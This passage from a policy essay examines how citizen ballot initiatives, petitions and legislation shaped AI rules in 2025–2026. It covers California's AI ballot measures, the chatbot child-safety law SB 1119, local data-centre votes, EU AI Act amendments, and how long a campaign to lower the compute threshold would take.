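| Montana | Make the initiative a fundamental right | Approved by 30 points |

*North Dakota Voters Defeat Measure to Require Constitutional Initiatives to Receive 60%* (Winger, 2026) describes the Dakota proposals. Most of the other results come from *Voters Are Siding with Direct Democracy in Seven States* (Sabino, 2026). Sabino groups California's Proposition 43 with the proposals on constitutional amendments, but the state's official voter guide shows that the measure concerned only local taxes. Proposition 43 was still undecided when O'Brien listed the results in *Democracy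 is on the ballot* (2026).

The Missouri and Montana amendments require judges to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law, to rules that burden initiative campaigns. To shorten the time for collecting signatures, for example, a state would have to show a compelling reason and choose the least restrictive means. The amendments do not protect an initiative from pre-emption.

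Legislatures elsewhere can still tighten the procedure by ordinary statute, as Florida and Oklahoma have recently done. The 60 percent rule would matter a lot for technical measures, which tend to attract well-funded opponents and confuse voters. Proposition 24 and the Swiss moratorium would both have failed under it.

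## The AI ballot measures of 2025 and 2026

Between October and December 2025, four proponents filed five AI initiatives in California, all proposed statutes for the November 2026 ballot. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the state's two bills on frontier AI had both started in the legislature, so the initiatives were a new route for rules of this kind. Ballotpedia described all five that December.

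| Proponent | What the measure would have done | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group | Banned minors from using certain chatbots, and smartphones from the school day; set damages for harm to children | Dropped in January 2026 for a joint text with OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Required chatbots to tell minors that they are AI, and companies to have a protocol on suicide | Rewritten as the joint text, which did not reach the ballot |
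| Poornima Ramarao and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | Created a board able to reverse a research charity's conversion into a for-profit company | No sign that it qualified |
| Alexander Oldham | Created a California AI Safety Commission to oversee frontier developers | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| Alexander Oldham | Created a commission to approve AI companies' plans for benefiting the public | Withdrawn in February 2026 |

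Ramarao is the mother of a former OpenAI employee who died in 2024, and OpenAI was the obvious target of her measure. It covered conversions since January 2024, so the board could have undone the restructuring that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had allowed. Money was probably the obstacle, since the campaign's website carried an open letter asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other rich people to fund it. Sponsors in Colorado also filed a measure, listed by the Colorado General Assembly as *2025-2026 #370 AI Regulation*, but withdrew it before the first hearing.

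### Oldham's AI Safety Commission

Oldham's plan for a safety commission is the closest any citizen has come to putting a full frontier AI law before American voters. He had worked in his family's boat-charter business near San Francisco and had never run a political campaign. SFist, citing an interview he gave to Politico, reports that he wrote his proposals without lawyers and used chatbots for the legal parts. The resulting *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) is 28 pages long and more carefully drafted than that history suggests.

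The law would have covered companies that met three conditions. A company had to have either its main frontier research site in California or at least 100 people there working on frontier AI. It had to meet two of six size criteria, such as a valuation above $10 billion or more than $500 million a year in AI research spending. It also had to control a system above a "Frontier Capability Threshold", which the commission would define by regulation.

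Each company would then have filed a plan for preventing or paying for five kinds of harm: job losses, safety risks, loss of human control, threats to democracy and concentration of power. The commission would certify companies whose plans matched the best practice that any of the companies had shown to be feasible. A certified company could expand its systems' capabilities after 14 days' notice. Others would have to give 45 days' notice, and the commission could delay their expansions for up to 180 days.

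The commission could issue a delay order only if a certified rival was already doing better, and it could not delay every company at once. If no developer had solved a safety problem, the commission could not delay anyone for failing to solve it. The law would therefore have done little for people who wanted a general pause in frontier development. Emergency orders were the exception, but they required substantial evidence of a grave danger and lasted 14 days, or up to 60 after a hearing.

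The text included interim tests to apply until the commission wrote its own. A system would have counted as frontier if it met any one of three:

- training with more than 10^26 FLOP, the figure that California's frontier AI statute also uses;
- scores good enough for a California licence in at least three of five professions (law, medicine, accounting, engineering and financial analysis);
- the capacity to work for more than 48 hours on complex tasks without human intervention.

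The exam test was already out of date when Oldham filed it. Chatbots had been passing versions of the bar and medical exams since 2023, so by 2026 the test would have applied to almost every general-purpose model that a covered company offered, including small and cheap ones. This would have made the FLOP test nearly redundant. The size tests would still have exempted small companies.

The 48-hour test has a different flaw, because it measures elapsed time. A model that finishes a week of human work in three hours would not meet it, while a slower model doing the same work might. The test would have become less useful each year as models got faster.

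The worst of the interim criteria concerned "capability expansion", the event that triggered the notice periods. One criterion was an improvement of at least 20 percent on any of four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), HumanEval (programming), and MATH and GSM8K (mathematics). A model that scores 84 percent would need to reach 100.8 percent to improve by 20 percent. The leading models had passed 84 percent on all four benchmarks before Oldham filed, so none of them could have triggered the criterion. The commission could name successor benchmarks by simple notice, but it would have had to do so at once for the criterion to apply to those models.

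The compute criterion for expansion had the opposite fault. It applied to any system that used 10^26 FLOP or 50 percent more than the company's previous best, whichever was lower. A developer whose best model had taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have had to give notice at 3 × 10^25. But once a developer had passed 10^26 FLOP, every later run above that figure counted as an expansion, even if it used less compute than the one before.

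These mistakes would not have lasted long. The commission would have had to start work within 180 days of the vote, and the interim threshold would have expired at most 150 days later, by about the end of September 2027. After that, the commission would have had to review its definition every year. It would have had 90 days to revise a threshold that new systems had gone well beyond or that missed dangerous systems, and 180 days to revise one that covered harmless systems. Four of the seven commissioners could have called an emergency review, and the new threshold would have applied on publication but lapsed after 180 days unless the commission confirmed it through ordinary rulemaking.

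That schedule depends on the agency working quickly. If the AI commission had missed its deadline by more than three years, as California's privacy agency did, the interim threshold would have continued to apply only to companies that had registered under it, and new companies would have faced none.

Oldham made other parts of the law much harder to change. Legislators could strengthen the law by a two-thirds vote, but narrowing its coverage or weakening its enforcement required another popular vote.

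| Part of the law | Who could change it |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold, including the FLOP, exam and 48-hour tests | The commission, at least once a year |
| The 10^26 figure in the company size tests | The commission |
| Dollar and staff figures in the size tests | Legislators could lower them; only voters could raise them |
| Exemption for models whose weights are openly released | Legislators could probably remove it; the commission could not |

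As investment in AI grows, more and more companies exceed the thresholds of a $10 billion valuation and $500 million in research spending, and raising those thresholds would have required a statewide vote. The condition about staff in California would also have excluded a developer with 90 frontier researchers and millions of users in the state, and given other developers a reason to move. Oldham wrote that only an express federal ban or the impossibility of obeying both laws could pre-empt his measure. But a state cannot rule out the other ground for pre-emption, obstruction of a federal purpose, which the carmakers are using in Massachusetts.

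He made the compute figure a starting number that an agency had to review by set dates, an approach that would still suit a campaign for a 10^24 threshold. The draft would have been better if it had treated the dollar figures the same way.

### Why Oldham withdrew

The California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026) records that Oldham could begin collecting signatures on 4 February 2026 and had until 3 August. Qualifying the initiative would have cost about $8.2 million at the average price per signature in 2024. Oldham told Politico that he never meant it as a serious campaign, only as a way to raise awareness.

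OpenAI looked into his background and found that his stepsister was a senior employee at its rival Anthropic, and that his mother was a friend and former investor of an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case against OpenAI. The company filed a complaint with the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign ethics regulator. OpenAI also questioned whether he had links to CANI, because Ramarao had filed on the same day as he had.

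Oldham denied any coordination. He said that he and his stepsister had not been close since his stepfather's death 20 years earlier, that he had met the entrepreneur a few times a decade ago, and that he had never heard of CANI. Anthropic said it had no connection with the measures and opposed them. The family ties are weak evidence of a hidden sponsor, and a sponsor with a large company's money would presumably have hired lawyers and signature gatherers.

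He withdrew within three weeks of getting clearance, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". SFist dates his decision to 24 February. The official notice, Hackeling (2026), in *Initiative*, is dated 26 February, and Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)* gives the same date for his other measure. Both measures rate level 0, and almost certainly would have without the complaint. OpenAI was entitled to ask who was behind a measure that would regulate it, but such a complaint is much harder for a citizen without a lawyer to deal with than for a company.

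### Two rival measures on children and chatbots

The measures on children's chatbots came from organisations that could afford a campaign. On 13 October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill by Senator Steve Padilla that requires companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship, to remind minors that they are talking to AI and to have a protocol on suicide and self-harm. The same day he vetoed a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that would have barred companies from offering such chatbots to children if the bots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation.

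Nine days later Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, filed an initiative that included much of the vetoed bill. According to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*, the initiative also proposed four risk classes for AI products that children use, mandatory safety audits, and a right for harmed minors to sue.

OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the vetoed bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. In December the company filed its own initiative, which largely repeated the law Newsom had signed. Each initiative provided that if both passed, the one with more votes would cancel the other. OpenAI could therefore have defeated the stricter measure by offering a milder one that won more votes, even if voters approved both.

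OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their efforts on 9 January 2026. The law firm Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk had filed the joint text, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), the day before. It filed the text as an amendment to an existing initiative, very probably OpenAI's, which avoided a new public comment period. Common Sense Media dropped its proposed bans on certain chatbots and on phones in schools. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reports that it also gave up the right to sue, leaving the attorney general to enforce the new duties. OpenAI accepted age estimation, yearly risk assessments, independent audits and a ban on advertising targeted at children.

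### The objections

Two groups that had sponsored other AI laws, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, wrote to legislators against the joint measure. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports their main complaint, that companies would have to guard only against "severe harm". The measure defined this as significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, which leaves out emotional distress. The complaint is fair about the risk assessments, on which most of the other duties depended, but separate clauses required reasonable steps against content that promotes eating disorders and against chatbots that foster emotional dependence.

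CITED's John Bennett also objected that later changes would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature, a requirement that came from OpenAI's draft rather than Steyer's. He thought this would make it very difficult to strengthen the rules as new dangers appeared. One party held more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, so it could have passed changes on its own, but a few doubters could have blocked them.

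The measure is an ordinary statute, because its filed text amends only the state's Business and Professions Code. Padilla claimed that it would change the state constitution and so be even harder to revise. CalMatters also reported it as a constitutional amendment, with the higher signature requirement of 874,641.

In March a wider coalition called on OpenAI to withdraw the measure. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) said the measure would limit families' ability to sue, at a time when at least seven families were suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. The measure kept the right to sue under Padilla's 2025 law and individual claims under other state laws, but it gave families no right to sue over its new duties and did not protect class actions.

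The sponsors took their demands to the legislature. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks had by then introduced new bills, which Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026) praised on 26 March. OpenAI endorsed Padilla's bill, SB 1119, at the end of August. The legislature passed it on 31 August and Newsom signed it on 10 September.

### How much of the measures became law

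| | Common Sense Media, October 2025 | Joint measure, January 2026 | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots banned for minors | Certain kinds | None | None |
| Harm that counts | Any actual harm to a child | Serious physical injury | Physical, financial and severe psychological harm; invasion of privacy; discrimination |
| Independent audits | Yes | Yes, with confidential reports | Yes, with confidential reports |
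| Who enforces | Harmed children could sue | The attorney general only, for the new duties | Public prosecutors, and harmed children in some cases |
| How legislators can change it | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Simple majority |

The definition of harm for SB 1119 comes from the bill's April version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) analyses. That version was stricter than the joint measure in several other ways. It set penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, compared with $1,000 and $10,000 in the joint measure. Companies had to alert parents with linked accounts within 12 hours of signs of serious risk, while the joint measure required only "timely" notice. Parents could shut off access for children under 16, compared with under 13 in the joint measure.

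Legislators softened the bill before passing it. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* relays a report that amendments on the last Friday of the session narrowed the cases in which families could sue, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried to speak to the governor that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had talked, and it is unclear whether Altman had any part in the change. Companies may also show children labeled advertising that does not use the children's data.

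Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the signed law sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents to threats of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could be liable. Both proposals got results without a public vote. Common Sense Media's original demand reached level 3 because it got binding rules without the ban. The joint measure did better because most of its main duties are now law, some in a stricter form.

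### Did the ballot threat move the legislature?

Legislators would very probably have written a bill without any initiative. Before Steyer filed his, Newsom had promised in his veto message to work with them on a new bill in 2026. According to the committee's analysis, SB 1119 came out of meetings that both houses held with interested groups in response to the veto.

The shared wording is better evidence of influence. The joint measure and the bill both define a child safety policy as "a public-facing document describing protective measures", and both make companies consider "differential risks across age groups and developmental stages". Other definitions match almost as closely. The joint text dates from 8 January and the bill's version from 25 March, so either the bill's drafters worked from the ballot measure or both texts took the language from an earlier draft.

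The timing suggests that legislators were not under pressure when they voted. The final vote came two months after the late-June deadline for withdrawing a measure, too late to strike a bargain like Alastair Mactaggart's in 2018 or to add anything to the November ballot. The sponsors of SB 1119 may have felt some pressure earlier in the year, because a successful OpenAI measure would have limited what they could legislate.

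The initiatives probably had more effect on OpenAI. The company had fought the 2025 bill, but Common Sense Media's filing gave it a reason to negotiate. After accepting audits and age checks in January, it would have had trouble calling them unworkable in August. OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), its letter to the governor, presents the bill as building on the ballot measure. Newsom, who had objected to a law that might shut minors out of AI altogether, now had a bill without a ban that the best-known chatbot company wanted him to sign.

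OpenAI had other motives too. Families were suing it, and *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) describes a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, launched that month, that already had many of the features the bill required. A company in that position loses little by supporting such a law, while its competitors have to catch up.

### The data-centre votes of 3 November 2026

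Voters did get to decide on the data centres that AI runs in. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states on 3 November, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

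The measures would tax, regulate or ban data centres. *Data Center Restrictions Make the Ballot in Dozens of US Cities* (Thornton, 2026) describes municipalities giving residents the chance to vote, so not all the measures came from signature drives. Measures that citizens drafted and won are at level 4.

Land-use measures were easier to win mainly because American towns and counties already have the legal authority to decide what may be built where, and routinely use it. Nobody had to create an agency or prove that the subject was a local matter. A state can still override a local ban, but the federal government does not run local zoning. Authority over AI models is less settled, and a state that adopts a rule about them has to expect a lawsuit over federal pre-emption.

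A local campaign is also much cheaper. It may need only a few thousand signatures, which volunteers can collect, and it has to persuade only one town. Residents needed no technical background to understand grievances such as electricity bills, water use, noise or air pollution, whereas Oldham would have had to explain to a whole state why a commission should define a capability threshold. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 72 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65 percent in March.

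The rules were also simple. Checking whether a banned building exists requires no measurement, and a ban is as easy to obey as the Swiss moratorium on modified crops. Many of the companies could also look for another site, so they had less reason to fight hard for any particular one. A statewide rule on models, by contrast, would have applied to OpenAI and its competitors wherever they put their servers, as long as they kept their researchers or their customers in California.

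The local votes on data centers do little to regulate AI itself. A company that loses in one town can build in another, and the safety duties for its models stay the same. Enough refusals could still slow the growth of computing power. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion that local opposition disrupted in the second quarter of 2026, before most of these votes took place.

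## Where citizens' demands can enter frontier AI rules, and how long they take

Towns could vote on data centres because they already controlled land use. Control over the rules for AI models is split among the European Commission, the EU's legislators, standards bodies, American state governments and, if it chooses to act, the US Congress. Officials can change some rules, such as guidelines, quickly, but the formal mechanisms open to citizens mostly don't apply to these.

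### Who can change each rule

The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold is easier to change than its American counterparts because the Commission can amend it by delegated act. Under *Article 97* of the amended AI Act, the Commission must first consult experts chosen by the member states. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, a month longer than usual, and either can extend that by three more. Experts from the Parliament and the Council may attend the Commission's preparatory meetings and receive the documents at the same time as the national experts, according to a recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 97*. Citizens don't have this access, but they can comment once the Commission publishes a draft, normally for four weeks.

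The Commission's power to change the threshold lasts five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on the power by about the start of November 2028, and the power then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes this by about May 2029. Campaigners could use those dates to ask legislators why the threshold has or has not changed.

The Commission can also classify an individual model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Someone worried about such a model could therefore send evidence to the panel without asking for a change in the law, though nobody would have to reply.

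The Act's scheduled reviews help campaigns less than they might. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission must assess the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, but not the compute threshold. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires an evaluation of the AI Office's powers by August 2028 and a report on the whole Act by August 2029. These reviews must take account of "other relevant bodies or sources", which is broad enough to include evidence from a campaign. But MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission missed the first yearly review of banned practices, due in August 2025.

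Under *Article 56*, the AI Office encourages and facilitates revisions of the code of practice "as appropriate", with no fixed date. More than a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups contributed to the first version, so an organised group can contribute without collecting signatures. A citizens' initiative is a poor way to change the code or the guidelines, because organisers must ask for a legal act. According to PPC Land, the AI Office also has three channels for reporting suspected breaches, but these help enforce existing rules rather than change them.

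In the United States, the best-known rules on frontier models are state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. No agency can change these figures, but the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. Voters could also rewrite the law by ballot initiative, but not before the next general election in November 2028. Local votes, like those held on data centres, are not an option because SB 53 bars cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

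New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to SB 53 and has the same two figures. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can issue regulations. The office can probably add detail to what companies must report but probably cannot change the figures in the statute. New York has no statewide ballot initiative, so citizens there have to persuade legislators or comment on draft regulations.

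| Rule | Who can change it | Citizen mechanism that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects; or new legislation | ECI; petition to the European Parliament; comments on a draft |
| EU safety duties for models with systemic risk, such as testing and incident reports | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | ECI; petition to the European Parliament |
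| EU list of banned practices | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | ECI; petition to the European Parliament |
| Code of practice | Its drafters, with the AI Office; the Commission assesses the result | Petition; taking part in the drafting |
| Commission guidelines | Commission alone | Petition |
| Technical standards | CEN and CENELEC | None directly; consumer groups can join committees |
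| SB 53 definitions | California's legislature, or its voters | Ballot initiative; petition |
| RAISE Act definitions | New York's legislature | Petition |

A federal law could make the last two rows irrelevant by overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. A president cannot override a state law by order, so the task force would have to convince judges that federal law or the Constitution already forbids that law.

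If Congress pre-empted the state laws and gave a federal agency the power to set thresholds, anyone could file a petition for rulemaking with that agency. If Congress set the thresholds itself and gave no agency that power, Americans could use neither a ballot initiative nor a petition for rulemaking to change them. Campaigners therefore have reason to check who would hold the rulemaking power in any federal bill.

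The AI Act similarly limits EU countries, which generally cannot add to the restrictions it harmonises. A petition to a national parliament cannot lower the compute threshold, but it might persuade the government to ask the EU to lower it.

### How the AI Act changed in 2026

The EU has already amended the AI Act once, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, and businesses were the first to press for the change. On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on some duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems (Agence Europe, *European Commission not opening door to generalised “grace period”*). Six days later, 43 associations asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act (Agence Europe, *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*). In September, a Commission official told members of the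 Parliament that an overall moratorium was "not on the table" (Euronews, 2025).

The Commission proposed a narrower delay on 19 November 2025. The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it entered into force on 27 July, a little over eight months after the proposal. The original Act took more than three years.

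The legislators had a strong reason to hurry. Without the Omnibus, most duties for high-risk systems would have applied six days later, on 2 August 2026, although the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The Commission also saved time by skipping an impact assessment, on the grounds that its changes were "technical in nature" (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

| Demand | Who made it | Result |
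|---|---|---|
| A two-year pause for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | Chief executives | 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems, 12 for those built into products; none for general-purpose models |
| No delay and no reopening of the Act | 43 associations | Refused |
| Fixed new dates instead of dates that depended on the standards | CCIA Europe, a technology trade association; Denmark and Ireland | Adopted |
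| No public registration for systems that companies judge not to be high-risk | DigitalEurope and Dot Europe, two trade associations | The Commission agreed; the legislators kept a simpler form of registration |
| A ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes | 57 members of the Parliament, Spain, France and children's groups | Adopted, with conditions |

Chief executives wanted relief for general-purpose models, but the Omnibus did not suspend the duties on developers of those models, which had applied since August 2025. It also left the 10^25 FLOP threshold unchanged. The Omnibus gave companies with high-risk products more than a year of extra time to comply but gave frontier developers little.

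Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposal with the industry's requests. CCIA and DigitalEurope both wanted the duties to start at least 12 months after the standards or other guidance appeared. The Commission proposed 12 months for systems built into products and six for stand-alone systems, with a final deadline for each. The match is close, but it is weaker evidence of influence than the campaigners suggest, because the missing standards gave the Commission a reason for delay independent of lobbying. Lobbying probably helped to bring about a new law in response to that problem, and to do so quickly. In the Commission's consultation, several business representatives asked for a new timeline, while NGOs and citizens disputed the need for one.

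### How the ban on nudification apps got in

The Commission's proposal did not ban "nudification" apps, which use AI to make sexual images of real people from ordinary photos. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok. Within days, people were using it to make sexualised images of women and girls without their consent, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*.

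By mid-January, 57 members of the Parliament from across the political spectrum had asked the Commission to ban such apps under the AI Act. They could point out that the Commission had missed its August review of banned practices. The same month, Spain proposed adding a ban to the Omnibus, according to the Government of Spain's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026).

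The Commission did not think this was necessary. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told members of the Parliament that existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act, were enough to ensure a degree of compliance (Agence Europe, *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*). The Act covers platforms that spread illegal images. But on 11 March the Commission confirmed in a letter to a member of the Parliament that no EU law banned the AI systems that make such images.

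National governments were divided, too. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland and Slovenia backed the idea. Belgium supported it as long as it did not delay the Omnibus. Finland opposed any new ban because slower negotiations would leave companies less certain about their duties in August. According to The Next Web, Germany and Slovakia then joined France and Spain in threatening to block the whole law unless it included the ban. The Council added it on 10 March, and the Parliament's main groups agreed to it the next day. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal began.

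Petitions played a minor part at most. The closest thing to one was Offlimits' *Unifying Voices Worldwide* (2026), a statement by children's organisations on 10 February that called for an immediate global ban. Later that month a joint letter published by Eurochild (2026) asked the Parliament to amend the relevant article of the AI Act in line with a global call of this kind. These groups gave legislators support and a specific article to amend, but Spain and the 57 members had already asked for a ban. The organisations' demand reached level 3, because the ban is binding but covers only the EU and has exceptions.

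The scandal created demand for a ban, and legislators could respond quickly because the Omnibus was already under negotiation. Members of the Parliament could add the ban to that bill, and governments that wanted it could hold up a law that others urgently needed. If industry had not pushed for the Act to be reopened, Spain would probably have had to persuade a sceptical Commission to propose a separate bill.

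The final text also shows how legislators can meet a simple public demand for a ban with a technical rule. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) prohibits companies from selling systems intended to make such images. It also prohibits them from selling general image generators that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the abuse. Engineers and regulators will have to work out how good a filter must be to meet that standard.

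### How long an initiative on the compute threshold would take

Scandals are unpredictable, so our organisers would have to plan around the ordinary procedure. The videogames initiative is the best recent guide to how long each step takes when a campaign succeeds.

| Step | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Request for registration until signing opened | 4 May to 31 July 2024 | 3 months |
| Collection of signatures | To 31 July 2025 | 12 months |
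| National checks and submission | To 26 January 2026 | 6 months |
| Commission's examination and reply | To 16 June 2026 | 4.5 months |
| Total | | About 25 months |

If our organisers requested registration on 1 January 2027 and went at the same pace, the Commission would reply in mid-February 2029, after its report on its delegated powers and about six months before its August report on the whole Act. The Commission could easily tell them to wait for that August report.

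If the Commission agreed to lower the threshold, it would still have to change the law. The table below allows an estimated six to twelve months for drafting a delegated act and consulting on it, plus three to six months for possible objections. For a statute, it assumes four months to prepare a bill, the time the Commission took after its glyphosate reply.

| What the Commission does | Time after its reply | Time since the request |
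|---|---|---|
| Refuses | None | 25 months |
| Adopts a delegated act | 9 to 18 months | 34 to 43 months |
| Proposes a law that passes as fast as the Omnibus | 12 months | 37 months |
| Proposes a law that passes as slowly as the AI Act | 43 months | 68 months |

An initiative to lower a threshold would have no deadline like the Omnibus's, which frightened both companies and governments, so a delegated act is the more realistic route. The Commission could also act before the initiative finished if it came to agree with the organisers.

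AI could change a great deal in that time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. If that pace held, time horizons would become roughly a hundred times longer in two years, after about 6.7 doublings, and a little over 120 times longer in the 25 months that the videogames organisers waited for a reply. Public models can now do some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, so after those 25 months models would manage tasks that take well over a year of full-time work.

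This is an illustration, not a forecast. The pace may speed up or slow down, and over the 68 months of the slowest route the same arithmetic gives an increase of about half a million times, which is not credible. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and METR says capabilities are becoming harder to measure. A model that can handle tasks a hundred times longer is not necessarily a hundred times more dangerous, and a 50 percent success rate is too low for many uses. Laws can also keep up without amendment if they apply to the most capable models at any given time.

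Delay is a bigger problem for a threshold in FLOP, because the organisers would have to choose the number two years before anyone could say whether it still made sense. If the computation used to train leading models kept doubling every six months, it would grow nearly twentyfold while they waited for a reply, which is more than the tenfold cut they want. By then, many more models might be above 10^25 anyway, and a threshold of 10^24 could cover models that nobody considers advanced. But if developers improved their models mainly through better algorithms, dangerous models could stay below either figure.

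### Should signatures decide a technical value?

Few people who signed for a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would know which models lie between that figure and 10^25, or what those models can do. A million signatures show that many people are worried, but they are not evidence about how well training compute predicts danger. With the lower threshold, the AI Office would also have to supervise more companies, and the guidelines on modified models would need changing. Signatories cannot revise their demand when new evidence appears, and none of them is accountable for a mistake. Massachusetts voters approved a car data platform that did not exist, and more than six years later the state's drivers still don't have it.

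These are good reasons not to set a threshold by counting signatures, but weaker reasons to leave the whole question to experts, because a threshold is also a political choice. Experts can estimate how many harmless models a lower threshold would cover and how many dangerous ones a higher threshold would miss. They have no special authority on how much extra work for developers is worth a smaller chance of disaster, and people who would live with the consequences can reasonably have a view on that.

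Officials can also call a decision technical when it is partly political. The Commission did so when it skipped an impact assessment for the Omnibus, although its proposal would delay protections for people assessed by high-risk AI systems for jobs or loans. According to Niestadt, the consumer organisation BEUC argued that the changes went far beyond targeted modification.

Citizens can also campaign for a numerical limit that experts have proposed, as the groups that petitioned over lead dust did. But there is much less settled evidence on which to base such a limit for AI.

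That is an argument for asking about procedure instead. Our organisers could ask for a law that required the Commission to:

- review the compute threshold every year by a fixed date;
- publish the evidence for its decision, including how many models the threshold covers and what tests show about models just below it;
- give reasons for keeping the number as well as for changing it.

Signatories can judge all of these demands without knowing what a FLOP is. The glyphosate initiative similarly won disclosure after the Commission had refused the proposed ban. Alexander Oldham's abandoned Californian proposal also made review dates central to its threshold rules.

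A review date needs some means of enforcement, however. The Commission missed its first yearly review of banned practices without any penalty, and it took a scandal to change the list. Governments can sometimes enforce a date in court. EU legislators had told the Commission to adopt delegated acts by December 2013 setting criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline and Sweden sued. In December 2015 the General Court ruled against the Commission, rejecting its argument that it first needed an impact assessment. The Commission adopted the first criteria in 2017. The AI Act sets no such date for the compute threshold.

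Procedural demands also take longer to meet. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, but it cannot use one to impose a yearly review on itself, because the statute sets the procedure. The organisers would need new legislation or have to settle for a Commission promise, which has only weak protection under the End the Cage Age judgment.

The more serious objection is that regular reviews favour whoever has the staff to take part in them. Companies can send lawyers and engineers to every consultation, while a campaign that has spent two years collecting signatures may have little energy left. The 43 associations had this risk in mind when they asked the Commission not to reopen the AI Act, and the delay they feared followed. But the reopening also led to the ban on nudification apps, because children's groups and sympathetic governments had a specific amendment ready. Organisers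 who ask for a yearly review should also plan who will take part in it.
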